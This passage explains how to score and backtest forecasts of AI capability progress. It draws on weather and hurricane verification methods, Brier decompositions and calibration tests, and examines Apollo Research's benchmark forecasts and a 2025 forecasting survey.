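A perfect forecaster scores 1, and someone who always says "no tornado" scores 0. The philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed subtracting the false alarm rate from the hit rate, which gives 0.52. A third formula, from the mathematician M. H. Doolittle, gives 0.36. All three are reasonable, so an evaluator should choose one in advance, as with scoring rules.

A forecaster of capability thresholds can also score high accuracy by always answering "no". Suppose a company forecasts every quarter whether a model will cross each of ten thresholds, and models cross four of them in three years. Answering "no" all 120 times would be 96.7% accurate but would miss all four crossings.

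Finley's forecasts did contain information, since a tornado followed 28% of his tornado forecasts and only 0.9% of the others. Some of his apparent false alarms may also have been correct forecasts of tornadoes that nobody reported, since he wrote that his 800 or so reporting stations were too few to cover the districts. A correct warning about an AI model can likewise look like a false alarm if nobody tests the model well enough to find the predicted ability.

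### What makes a forecast good

Finley's critics disagreed partly because they had different ideas of a good forecast. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguished three types of goodness. Consistency is agreement between the forecast and what the forecaster believes, and proper scoring rules encourage it. Quality is agreement between forecasts and outcomes. Value is the benefit to someone who uses the forecast to make a decision.

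A forecast's value to its users depends on more than its quality. The Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a group of weather scientists linked to the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), gives the example of forecasting clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which is accurate but useless. Finley's forecasts were valuable to some people despite the 72 false alarms. Someone who finds it worthwhile to take shelter whenever the chance of a tornado is above 10% does better by following his forecasts than by always or never taking shelter. The forecasts are worthless to someone who would take shelter only above 50%, because the chance of a tornado was just 28% even when he forecast one.

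### Splitting the Brier score

Murphy divided quality into nine attributes, and in 1973 he showed that the Brier score combines three of them. Put forecasts with the same stated probability into one group. If group k has n_k of the N forecasts, a stated probability of P_k and an observed frequency of f_k, and f is the frequency across all the forecasts, then

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

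- Reliability = Σ (n_k/N)(f_k − P_k)². This measures calibration, and zero is best.
- Resolution = Σ (n_k/N)(f_k − f)². This measures how well the forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones, and higher is better.
- Uncertainty = f(1 − f). This depends only on the events.

Suppose a forecaster answers 100 questions about whether a model will reach a certain benchmark score within six months.

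| Stated probability | Forecasts | Came true | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| 40% | 30 | 12 | 40% |
| 80% | 20 | 18 | 90% |

Overall, 40% of the forecast events happened. Reliability is 0.5 × 0.1² + 0.2 × 0.1², or 0.007. Resolution is 0.5 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.5², or 0.070. Uncertainty is 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.240. The Brier score is therefore 0.007 − 0.070 + 0.240, or 0.177. Better calibration could lower it by only 0.007, so this forecaster should work on distinguishing events that will happen from those that won't.

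Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives an easier way to get the same numbers. The method replaces each stated probability with the frequency observed in its group, so 10% becomes 20% and 80% becomes 90%. These recalibrated forecasts score 0.170, while a constant forecast of 40% scores 0.240. Reliability is the original score minus the recalibrated score (0.177 − 0.170), and resolution is the constant forecast's score minus the recalibrated score (0.240 − 0.170). The method works with any scoring rule, so it can also decompose the CRPS of forecasts for a threshold date.

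The recalibrated score is too favorable because it uses the outcomes to correct the forecasts. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* warns that an assessment based on these terms alone will be misleading. In the extreme case where all 100 forecasts had different probabilities, every group would contain one question, every observed frequency would be 0% or 100%, and the "recalibrated" forecasts would be perfect. An evaluator with few forecasts should use a few wide groups.

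A reliability diagram plots the observed frequency in each group of forecasts against the stated probability. Perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal. Here two points are above it, at (10%, 20%) and (80%, 90%), because events in those groups happened more often than forecast. The diagram should show the number of forecasts behind each point, because gaps of the same size can be stronger or weaker evidence of miscalibration. If the true frequency in the first group were 10%, ten or more of its 50 events would happen only 2.5% of the time. If the true frequency in the second group were 80%, 18 or more of its 20 events would happen 21% of the time, so that gap could easily be luck.

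### Calibration and sharpness of a distribution

For a full distribution, the equivalent check uses the probability integral transform (PIT), which is the probability the forecast gave to outcomes up to and including the one that occurred. In the previous section, Ben gave a 10% chance of a crossing by month 6 and 30% by month 12. If a model crosses in month 10, two-thirds of the way between them, the PIT value is 0.23. Over many forecasts, a calibrated forecaster's PIT values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their histogram is flat.

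| Shape of the histogram | What it means for threshold dates |
|---|---|
| Flat | Consistent with good calibration |
| U-shaped | The distributions are too narrow, and too many crossings come at the extremes |
| Dome-shaped | The distributions are too wide |
| Piled up near 0 | Models cross earlier than forecast |
| Piled up near 1 | Models cross later than forecast |

The same histogram shows the coverage of an 80% prediction interval, which is the share of values between 0.1 and 0.9. The review *Forecasting* (2020) advises choosing the number of bars carefully when there are few forecasts. With 20 forecasts and ten bars, at least one bar will usually be empty even if the forecaster is perfectly calibrated.

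If no model has crossed the threshold by month 18, the evaluator knows only that Ben's PIT value is above 0.5. Leaving out unfinished forecasts like this one would make the histogram pile up near 0 even if the forecasts were calibrated.

A flat histogram doesn't prove that forecasts are useful. A forecaster who said 40% on all 100 benchmark questions would have had perfect calibration and a Brier score of 0.240. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, therefore proposed that forecasters maximise sharpness subject to calibration. In Murphy's formula, once the reliability term is zero, the score is uncertainty minus resolution, so the forecaster can lower it only by moving probabilities away from the average while keeping them calibrated. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) extends this result to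 other scores, for which the sharpest calibrated forecast also has the lowest expected penalty.

Calibration has to come before sharpness. If the forecaster in the example had rounded 10% down to 0% and 80% up to 100%, the forecasts would have been sharper, but the Brier score would have worsened from 0.177 to 0.192.

### Choosing a reference forecast

A Brier score of 0.177 means little until someone compares it with the score of a simple alternative. For any penalty whose best value is zero, the skill score is

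skill = 1 − (forecast's score / reference forecast's score)

A skill of 100% is perfect, 0% is no better than the reference, and a negative value is worse. Compared with a reference that always forecasts 40%, the forecaster's skill is 1 − 0.177/0.240, or 26%.

Three reference forecasts suit AI:

- **No change.** The best time horizon or benchmark score stays where it is, and no model crosses a new threshold. This is a fair standard over a few weeks but very weak over a year.
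- **Continuation of the recent trend.** The forecaster extends a line fitted to the data available on the forecast date, with a spread based on how far similar lines have missed in the past. This suits time horizons and unsaturated benchmarks.
- **The historical rate of threshold crossings.** This suits thresholds with no usable data series. If companies had watched ten thresholds for four years and models had crossed four, the rate would be 10% per threshold per year.

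The choice of baseline can determine whether a forecaster appears skilled. Suppose the best time horizon among AI models is 8 hours and has been doubling every 4 months, so the trend gives 64 hours in a year. A forecaster predicts 45 hours, and the outcome is 128. Measured in doublings, the forecaster is off by about 1.5, a no-change forecast by 4 and the trend forecast by 1. The forecaster's skill is therefore 62% against no change and −51% against the trend. Anyone who claims expertise in AI progress should have to do better than the trend forecast.

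Siegert found a milder version of this with real forecasts of European summer temperatures from 1983 to 2009, a period of warming. The forecasts scored 36% better on the CRPS than the long-run record, but only 23% better than a simple forecast based on the previous summer. Siegert concludes that the long-run average is often a poor reference when the data have a trend, as AI data nearly always do.

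The rate of crossings is hard to estimate from so few events. Four crossings in 40 threshold-years are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 26% a year, even if the rate is constant, and companies also rewrite their thresholds. The rate must come from data that predate the forecast period. In 1889 the meteorologist H. H. Clayton criticized Gilbert for basing his allowance for luck on the number of tornadoes in the same months that Finley was forecasting.

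Skill scores become erratic when events are rare. Suppose a forecaster says 10% on 20 questions and the reference is 5%. The forecaster's skill is −300% if none of the events happen, −5% if one does, and +3% if two do. The reference's score also depends on the outcomes, so an error lowers skill much more when the reference happens to do well. For this reason, as Gneiting and Raftery note, skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. For the Brier score, the benefit of hedging becomes negligible with many independent forecasts, but AI forecasters rarely have many. It is safer to pay or rank forecasters by their plain scores and publish the skill alongside.

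### How weather services make checking routine

Weather services routinely check their forecasts using shared definitions. Under WMO guidelines, for example, rain means an accumulation of more than 0.2 millimetres, which settles in advance whether a drizzle counts. The Joint Working Group publishes standard formulas with worked examples and lists free software from other organisations for calculating them.

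The US National Hurricane Center issues a forecast for every tropical cyclone in its area every six hours, predicting its position and strength up to five days ahead. After each season, it compares these forecasts with its final reconstruction of each storm's path and publishes the errors. Its reference forecast for position is CLIPER5, a simple model that uses past storms and the present storm's motion but no information about the current state of the atmosphere. The table gives the Atlantic results from *Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026). A nautical mile is 1.85 kilometres.

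| Hours ahead | Forecasts checked | Average official error (nautical miles) | Average CLIPER5 error (nautical miles) | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 191 | 32.6 | 89.2 | 63.5% |
| 48 | 148 | 53.4 | 190.6 | 72.0% |
| 72 | 111 | 85.2 | 293.6 | 71.0% |
| 120 | 64 | 162.0 | 438.5 | 63.1% |

The reference also shows whether a season was hard to predict. In 2025, the centre's average error in forecasting Atlantic wind speed 48 hours ahead was 13.7 knots, up from 10.0 over the previous five years. The reference model's error also rose, from 16.5 to 23.1 knots, because an unusually large share of the storms strengthened suddenly. Measured against that model, the centre's skill rose slightly, from 39.4% to 40.7%. After a year of surprising AI progress, the same comparison would show whether a forecaster had got worse or the year had been harder to predict.

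Several of the National Hurricane Center's practices would be easy to copy. If the centre issues a special update between regular forecasts, it still scores the original. It compares forecasts only on cases that all of them covered, and it publishes unwelcome results. Its 2025 report records that it narrowly missed its official target for position errors at 48 hours (53.4 nautical miles against 52), and that a Google DeepMind model did slightly better than the centre's own forecasters up to 72 hours ahead. Anyone can recalculate the averages, because the centre's *Forecast Verification* archive holds individual errors from 1970 to 2025.

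The centre also uses its past errors to set its uncertainty range. The "cone" on its maps is made of circles sized to contain two-thirds of its position errors from the past five years. For Atlantic storms in 2026, the radius is 62 nautical miles for forecasts 48 hours ahead and 200 for those 120 hours ahead. An AI forecaster could set prediction intervals the same way, using the errors in their own past forecasts, measured in doublings.

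Other services publish similar checks. The UK Met Office's *Tropical cyclone verification northern hemisphere 2025* compares its forecasts with storm positions reported by centres in Japan and the United States, so the forecaster doesn't supply the observations. By contrast, none of the AI policies described earlier requires a yearly comparison of forecasts with outcomes.

### Too few thresholds

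The hurricane centre's Atlantic record for 2020 to 2024 contains 1,270 position forecasts for 48 hours ahead. Successive forecasts of the same storm are related, so the record contains fewer than 1,270 independent cases, but each season adds new storms. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability levels in each of three areas, so there can be only six first crossings in total.

An evaluator may miss even serious overconfidence when the record is small. Suppose a forecaster publishes 20 independent prediction intervals, each meant to contain the outcome with 90% probability. If the intervals are calibrated, the expected number of hits is 18, and the chance of 15 or fewer is 4.3%. An evaluator could reasonably treat 15 or fewer as grounds for doubt. But if the intervals really contain the outcome only 75% of the time, the forecaster will still get 16 or more hits in 41.5% of such records,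 and the evaluator will miss the problem.

The table repeats the calculation for other sample sizes, keeping the chance of wrongly doubting a calibrated forecaster below 5%.

| Forecasts | Grounds for doubt | Chance of doubting a calibrated forecaster | Chance of catching one with 75% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 hits or fewer | 0.9% | 10.4% |
| 10 | 6 or fewer | 1.3% | 22.4% |
| 20 | 15 or fewer | 4.3% | 58.5% |
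| 50 | 40 or fewer | 2.5% | 83.6% |
| 100 | 84 or fewer | 4.0% | 98.9% |

Passing the test is therefore weak evidence of calibration. Even 20 hits out of 20 are compatible with a true coverage of about 86%. A small record can still be enough to identify a very bad forecaster. If a forecaster's 90% intervals contained the outcome only half the time, a test on 20 forecasts would detect the problem 99% of the time.

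One way to get more cases is to pool related questions, such as those about different benchmarks, companies and types of risk. These add less evidence than the same number of independent questions would, because a single model release can settle several of them at once.

Pooling can also hide the errors that matter most. Suppose a forecaster publishes 100 intervals, each with a stated 90% probability of containing the outcome. Of the 80 intervals for ordinary benchmarks, 78 contain the outcome, but of the 20 for dangerous abilities, only 12 do. Overall coverage is 90%, matching the stated probability, even though coverage for dangerous abilities is 60%.

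The Joint Working Group warns that mixing unlike cases can also exaggerate skill. Suppose 80% of 50 benchmark questions resolve yes, but only 10% of 50 threshold questions do. A forecaster who knows only these two rates, and assigns each question the rate for its type, gets a Brier score of 0.125. A constant forecast of the overall rate, 45%, scores 0.2475. Measured against that constant forecast, the forecaster appears to have a skill of 49%, despite being unable to tell one threshold question from another. An evaluator can prevent this by using a separate reference forecast for each type of question and reporting results for each type as well as overall.

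Another reply is to score forecasts of quantities that can be checked soon, such as next quarter's best time horizon or the success rate in a standard hacking exercise. Forecasting five of these every quarter would produce 40 outcomes in two years, which would quickly expose forecasters whose ranges are much too narrow. However, good short-range results may not carry over to longer forecasts, as the hurricane centre's record shows. Its forecasters also give the probability that a patch of disturbed weather will become a tropical cyclone, and they made 721 such forecasts for the eastern North Pacific in 2025. According to Cangialosi and colleagues, the probabilities for the next two days were generally well calibrated, but those for the next seven days were too low across most of the range. Forecasts of threshold dates often look years ahead, and they also depend on the link between the measured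 quantity and the dangerous ability, which short-range scores do not measure.

Earthquake forecasting has the same shortage of large events, and seismologists partly compensate by testing forecasts on smaller ones. In most regions, earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each one-unit increase in magnitude. A region with one earthquake of magnitude 7 or more per century should therefore have about one of magnitude 5 or more per year. Seismologists can test ten years of forecasts registered in advance against about ten of the smaller earthquakes, although the region will probably have no large one in that time. They can also test one method in many regions at once.

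AI forecasters can also register their forecasts in advance, but they have no comparable rule linking common, harmless advances to rare, dangerous ones. AI companies are also a poor substitute for separate regions, because they use similar chips and methods and copy each other's successes. A breakthrough that makes the forecast for one company wrong is likely to make the forecasts for the others wrong in the same year.

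## Backtesting a forecasting method on past models

Forecasters have few live outcomes to learn from, but they can also learn from past ones by backtesting a method. They apply it using only the data available at an earlier date and compare its forecasts with what happened next.

1. Choose a past date, such as 1 January 2024, and collect only the scores, release dates and corrections that were public by that day.
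2. Fit the method to those data alone. This includes choosing the curve, the models and the starting date of the trend.
3. Forecast the best score 3, 6 and 12 months later, with a prediction interval.
4. Score the forecasts against the results, and score a simple reference forecast on the same cases.
5. Move the date forward by three months, add the new data and repeat until the data run out.

The backtest should use forecasts made as far ahead as the decision requires. If a company needs six months to build its safeguards, the backtest should measure how well the method predicts six months ahead. In step 5, a forecaster can keep all the old data (an expanding window) or drop the oldest (a rolling window). A rolling window adapts faster when the trend changes but leaves fewer models for fitting the trend.

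### Why a random test set is not enough

Machine-learning researchers often test a method by random cross-validation. They hide a random share of the data, fit the method to the rest and predict the hidden part. When the data follow a trend over time, this means fitting the method to results from models released after the ones it predicts.

Suppose that one leading model comes out every month for four years, and that time horizons double every 7 months for the first three years and every 4 months in the fourth. If someone hides a random tenth of the models and fits a straight line to the logarithms of the other horizons, the predictions miss by only about 0.2 doublings on average, because the fit includes models from the faster fourth year. A forecaster at the end of the third year would have extended the 7-month trend and missed by 0.7 doublings on average over the next year, and by 1.3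 at the end of it.

Random splits can check whether two measures agree. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined results from 38 benchmarks into one capability scale. They used a random 60% of the models that also had METR time horizons to fit a formula for converting capability scores into time horizons, and checked it on the remaining 40%. The measures agreed closely, with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be perfect). But they also used the formula to convert a capability forecast for October 2028 into a time horizon of 17 weeks, and the random split did not test whether the formula would hold for models released three years later.

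### How later information gets into a backtest

Even if the models are in the right order, their scores may date from after the forecast date being tested. METR first published its time horizons in March 2025 and has revised them since, so a backtest that forecasts from 2023 using the current file relies on measurements that nobody had in 2023. Economists deal with this problem by keeping old versions of official statistics, called vintages. AI forecasters could do the same with a dated record like Costa's, which includes corrections, changes of method and findings of contamination.

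Hindsight can also bias the choice of benchmarks. Suppose researchers publish 30 new benchmarks in a year, and a forecaster predicts that scores on all of them will follow an S-curve. Scores on ten of them do, and those ten become famous. On the other 20, models stay near zero or reach the ceiling immediately, and people stop reporting the results. A backtest on the ten famous benchmarks would make the method look right every time, though it was right a third of the time. The evaluator should instead include every benchmark that met a fixed standard on the simulated forecast date, such as having scores for at least five models.

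People who design a forecasting method today already know how past models performed. Adding a term for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, will improve the method's backtest results for 2025, but few forecasters would have included that term in 2023. Only live forecasts fully remove the advantage of hindsight.

### How trying many methods produces a good one by chance

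Researchers in finance call this problem backtest overfitting. Investors often judge a trading strategy by its Sharpe ratio, which is its average return above that of a safe investment, divided by the volatility of its returns. If a strategy has no merit, its true Sharpe ratio is zero, but the ratio measured over five years will typically be off by about 1/√5, or 0.45. The best of 45 independent strategies of this kind will on average have a measured ratio 2.2 times that error, or about 1. That looks respectable, but an investor who buys the strategy can expect to earn no more than the safe investment would.

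A capability forecasting method can do well in a backtest by chance. Suppose a method is no better than extending the trend, so it has a 50% chance of beating the trend in each test period. With three test periods, it has a 12.5% chance of beating the trend in all of them. If a forecaster tries N independent methods of this kind, the chance that at least one beats the trend in all three periods is 1 − (1 − 0.125)^N.

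| Methods tried | Chance that one wins all 3 periods | Chance that one wins all 5 periods |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 3% |
| 6 | 55% | 17% |
| 20 | 93% | 47% |
| 50 | 99.9% | 80% |

Similar methods make similar errors, so 50 variants of one method might count as only ten independent methods. But forecasters can easily try many methods without noticing, since three starting dates, four curves and two ways of selecting models already make 24 combinations.

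Forecasters should publish the results of every version they tried. They can also choose a method using the earlier periods, then score it once on a final period they had set aside. A method that won the earlier periods by luck has only a 50% chance of winning the final one.

### Apollo's six methods

In February 2025, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, working with the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, published a backtest of six forecasting methods along with forecasts for January 2026. The backtest used 38 open-weight models released between March 2023 and September 2024 and six benchmarks from a public leaderboard: IFEval (following instructions), BBH (varied reasoning problems), MATH Level 5 (hard competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science), MUSR (multi-step reasoning) and MMLU-Pro (general knowledge).

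Each method starts from either a model's training compute or its release date. Two of the methods predict the benchmark score y directly from this input x with an S-curve:

y = σ(ax + b), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u))

The other four go through a measure of general ability, z:

z = cx + d, then y = σ(ez + f)

Pimpale and colleagues set z to either the model's Elo rating, which comes from users' votes on Chatbot Arena, or "PC-1". PC-1 is the weighted combination of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models, about 80% in earlier research. They fitted the straight line only to frontier models, meaning those that beat everything released earlier or trained with less compute. They fitted the S-curve from z to y on all models.

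They ordered the models by release date and split them into four equal groups. They fitted each method on the first group and tested it on the second, then fitted it on the first two and tested it on the third, and so on. The table gives each method's typical error (root mean square) on frontier models, in percentage points.

| Intermediate measure | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
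|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Predicting PC-1 from release date, and then the benchmark score from PC-1, gave the smallest error, but Pimpale and colleagues used Elo for their live forecasts. Companies no longer disclose training compute for most frontier models, which ruled out forecasting from compute. Calculating PC-1 requires a model's scores on several benchmarks, which were not always available, while nearly every public frontier model had an Elo rating. Elo ratings also have no ceiling, although a rating is meaningful only relative to the other models that users were voting on at the time.

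This was a reasonable choice, and publishing all six results lets readers judge it. If the direct method from release date is the trend forecast, adding Elo cut the error by 24%. Compute predicted Elo very well within the data (R² above 0.91), but using compute to predict Elo and then Elo to predict the benchmark gave the largest error of the six, so a close fit to past data is a poor guide to how well a method will forecast.

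The backtest was a weak test of the forecasts that followed, for several reasons:

- The models spanned only 18 months, and some test windows were as short as two months. The live forecasts looked 11 months ahead or more.
- Few of the models in each window were at the frontier, so the difference between 8.2 and 9.5 points could easily be luck.
- Pimpale and colleagues measured the error of single predictions. They did not check how often their intervals contained the outcome.
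- The test benchmarks consisted mostly of questions and answers, while the live forecasts concerned agents, which use tools over many steps.

The backtest also used some information from after the forecast dates. Nine of the 38 models date from 2023, but the leaderboard and MMLU-Pro did not exist until 2024, so nobody could have made the earliest forecasts at the time. Pimpale and colleagues recalculated PC-1 using only earlier data, but their data list just one Elo rating per model, apparently from the time of the study. Some scores also look wrong. Qwen2.5-72B, a large model, scores 1% on MATH Level 5, while the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B scores 17%. The marking program probably failed to recognise correct answers.

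### What happened to the live forecasts

The live forecasts covered three benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified tests software repair, Cybench has 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and RE-Bench has seven machine-learning research tasks. On RE-Bench, a score of 0 matches the performance of the model's starting code, and a score of 1 matches that of human experts.

Pimpale and colleagues made separate forecasts for low and high elicitation. The low-elicitation forecasts were for models in their own simple scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools. This scaffold provided two command shells and a file editor, with a limit of 50 messages and 2 million tokens. The high-elicitation forecasts were for the best publicly reported results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the best scores at the end of 2024 and 2025.

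| Benchmark | End of 2024 | Low forecast for January 2026 | High forecast for January 2026 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 54% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 55% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 0.73 | None | 1.13 |

The high forecast overestimated the SWE-bench Verified score by 6 points and underestimated the Cybench score by 16 points. The typical error was 12 points, somewhat worse than the 9.5 in the backtest, though two outcomes are too few to show a real difference. On both benchmarks, the forecast was closer than an assumption of no change, which would have missed by 9 and 47 points.

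The method assumed that SWE-bench Verified scores could reach 100%, but OpenAI's count of faulty tasks implies a maximum of about 84%. Some of the 6-point error may therefore come from faulty tasks in the benchmark. Epoch AI doubted this explanation, citing analyses that put the share of faulty questions at 5% to 10%.

Comparing the low forecasts with the best public scores would be unfair. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the simple scaffold and 62% with the best public one. That 29-point difference is larger than either error in the high forecasts. Testing the 54% and 55% forecasts would require running the models of January 2026 in the original scaffold with the original limits.

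The RE-Bench comparison is also imperfect. Pimpale and colleagues based the 0.73 forecast on METR's tests, which involved little elicitation, and the 1.13 is Gemini 3 Pro's average on only five of the seven tasks. Even if the model had made no progress on the other two, its average would have been 0.81 (5 × 1.13 / 7), which is still above the forecast. The missing tasks therefore cannot explain why the forecast was too low, but a difference in elicitation might.

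### When Cybench passed 90%

Pimpale and colleagues also forecast when the best agents would reach 90% on Cybench. Their best estimate was December 2026, with a 95% interval from April 2026 to April 2029.

A model passed that mark almost two months before the interval began and ten months before the central estimate. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, which was public by 6 February 2026, gives an average success rate of 93% on single attempts. The best score at the end of 2025 was 82%, so the crossing came in the first weeks of 2026. Under the forecast, the chance of a crossing before April was 2.5%.

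Someone applying a strict settlement rule could dispute the date, because Anthropic ran only 37 of the 40 tasks, citing infrastructure and time limits. If Opus 4.6 had failed every attempt at the other three, its score would have been 86%. To reach 90% on the full set, it would have needed to succeed in about 53% of its attempts at those three. This seems likely, since it solved each of the 37 at least once in 30 attempts.

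One miss doesn't prove that the forecasters' other intervals were too narrow, but this one has two likely causes. Pimpale and colleagues calculated the interval by resampling the models in their data, which does not allow for a change in how companies train models. They also noted that few people had tried to get the best out of models on Cybench, so the "high elicitation" forecast extended scores that were low partly for lack of effort. Some of the team said in Apollo Research's summary of the study, *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), that they considered the estimates too conservative.

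The forecast for expert-level performance on RE-Bench had a much wider interval, from August 2025 to May 2033, with a best estimate of December 2026. If Gemini 3 Pro's five tasks are representative, a model reached that level by the end of 2025, a year before the best estimate but inside the interval. However, a range of almost eight years would have been of little use to a regulator.

### Predicting ability from scale

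A company forecasting its own next model knows how much compute it plans to use, so it can try to predict ability from scale. The usual approach is to predict the model's pretraining loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token in text it hasn't seen, and then to predict benchmark scores from the loss. A common formula for the first step, known as Chinchilla, is

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

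Here N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D is the number of training tokens. The company estimates the other values from small models.

Loss can be very predictable if the training recipe stays the same. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a formula to small models of particle physics data and then trained five larger ones, using up to 113 times as much compute as the largest run in the fit. The predicted losses were all within 1% of the measured ones. Results for language models are less reassuring. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the Chinchilla formula on larger runs than those it was fitted to, and the formula's predictions got worse as the difference in compute grew.

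The second step is harder. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found only 18 (39%) on which performance improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, results were noisy, showed no trend, got worse with scale, rose and then fell, or jumped suddenly. The pattern could also change with experimental details. On a test of common sense, performance rose and then fell in one study but improved steadily in another, which used different models and a different number of answer choices.

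Forecasts based on past models are more reliable when the training data stays the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes 2025 research in which models with the same loss had similar abilities, even when they differed in size and design, as long as they were trained on the same data. Companies change their data between generations, so a relationship measured on the last model may not hold for the next.

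Sudden jumps are the greatest concern for capability thresholds. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues described abilities as "emergent" if small models lacked them and larger ones had them. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose a task has ten steps and counts as solved only if every step is right. If success on each step rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, success on the whole task goes from 0.1% to 3% to 35%. A forecaster who tracks only completed tasks would see almost no progress and then a jump, even though the models improved steadily on the individual steps. Lourie and colleagues cite later work in which some jumps remained even with better scoring.

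A backtest can hide the danger of a sudden jump in scores. If every model so far has scored between 0% and 2% on a test, a method that always predicts 1% will have an excellent record until a model scores much higher.

Other researchers have looked for patterns in existing models instead of training their own. In 2024, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto introduced "observational scaling laws", the source of Apollo's PC-1 measure. David Owen found that same year that compute could predict average performance on a large collection of tasks but not performance on individual tasks. Rules about dangerous abilities usually depend on a particular skill, so predicting the average is not enough.

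Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, backtested estimates of a different target, the score that only the top 2% of models exceed at each level of pretraining compute after all further training. They fitted this boundary to open-weight models from one period and tested it on those from the next, for three pairs of periods. If the boundary held, 98% of the new models would score at or below it. On four of the same six benchmarks that Apollo used, the actual share was within 2 percentage points of that. On MATH Level 5, and to a lesser extent IFEval, more of the new models exceeded the boundary than expected.

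These results are encouraging but limited. With a 98% target, an error of 2 points can mean that 4% of models score above the boundary instead of 2%, and those are the models that matter most for safety. Most of the periods lasted three months, and Zhang and colleagues tested each boundary only within the range of compute it had been fitted to. A company planning its largest model yet has to forecast beyond that range. Compute also explained only part of the improvement in scores. The estimated best score on MATH Level 5 for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end, while on MMLU-Pro it rose from 15% to 52%.

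### When training methods change

A backtest measures how well a method worked under past conditions. Nearly all the models used in Apollo's forecasts came from a period when progress depended mainly on larger pretraining runs. Reasoning models, beginning with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024, added another source of progress.

Ho and colleagues tested the effect of this change by fitting a trend to their capability scale using data up to September 2024, deliberately choosing the least favourable cut-off date. The trend slightly underestimated capabilities over the following year, when every model that advanced the frontier was a reasoning model.

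The error was much larger in time horizons. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, fitted METR's trend to frontier models released before February 2025 and compared it with the eight that followed. All eight were above the line, and the median horizon was 3.6 times the prediction. That is 1.85 doublings, so a threshold would arrive about 7 months earlier than forecast with a 4-month doubling time and 13 months earlier with a 7-month one. The same error looks slight on Ho and colleagues' scale, where their formula converts a 3.6-fold difference in time horizon to only 0.35 points, roughly the gap between o1 and GPT-5.

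One change in the trend could have caused all eight misses, so they are not eight independent failures. Malo and colleagues also had hindsight, since they used METR's later scores and chose the cut-off because coding agents arrived then.

Forecasters can learn little from past data about how often such changes happen. If a three-year backtest contains one, the true rate could be anywhere from about one a century to almost two a year. The next change could also slow progress or affect only some abilities. Forecasters should therefore report the error for each period, because an average over many periods with small errors can hide a very large error in one of them.

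Forecasters can also include a change of method, with a stated probability, when they simulate the threshold date. In the earlier example, a model with an 8-hour time horizon was 17.5 months from the 167-hour threshold at a 4-month doubling time. A jump of 1.85 doublings, the size found in the backtest, would cut that to about 10 months. Forecasters have to judge the probability of such a jump themselves.

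## How past forecasts of AI progress have scored

Even a statistical forecast depends on human judgement, because somebody has to pick the trend and decide how likely it is to break. Past judgements about AI have been biased, meaning that outcomes tended to fall on the same side of the median, and overconfident, meaning that too many outcomes fell outside the prediction intervals. Bias is corrected by moving the median, and overconfidence by widening the intervals. A forecaster who is far too low one year and equally far too high the next may be badly overconfident without being biased.

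### What 421 people expected of 2025

The website AI Digest asked its readers to forecast AI progress to the end of 2025, about a year ahead, and 421 people answered. Epoch AI analysed the results. AI Digest recruited mainly through X and its own newsletter, so the respondents were not typical of AI researchers or the public. Half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

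| Question | When they forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OpenAI's cybersecurity risk level rises to medium | Low | 60% chance | Yes |
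| Its model autonomy risk level rises to medium | Low | 65% chance | Yes |
| Its biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear risk level rises to high | Medium | 30% chance | Yes |
| Its persuasion risk level rises to high | Medium | 40% chance | Not settled |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

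The median forecasts were almost exact on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, 20 points too low on Cybench and 7 points too high on SWE-bench Verified. Some respondents underestimated Cybench because they thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test, which might attract scrutiny. Forecasts settled by published scores therefore combine predictions about what companies will publish with predictions about what models can do. Other respondents didn't check which scores were possible, and a few forecast RE-Bench scores above 1.82, roughly the highest the test allows.

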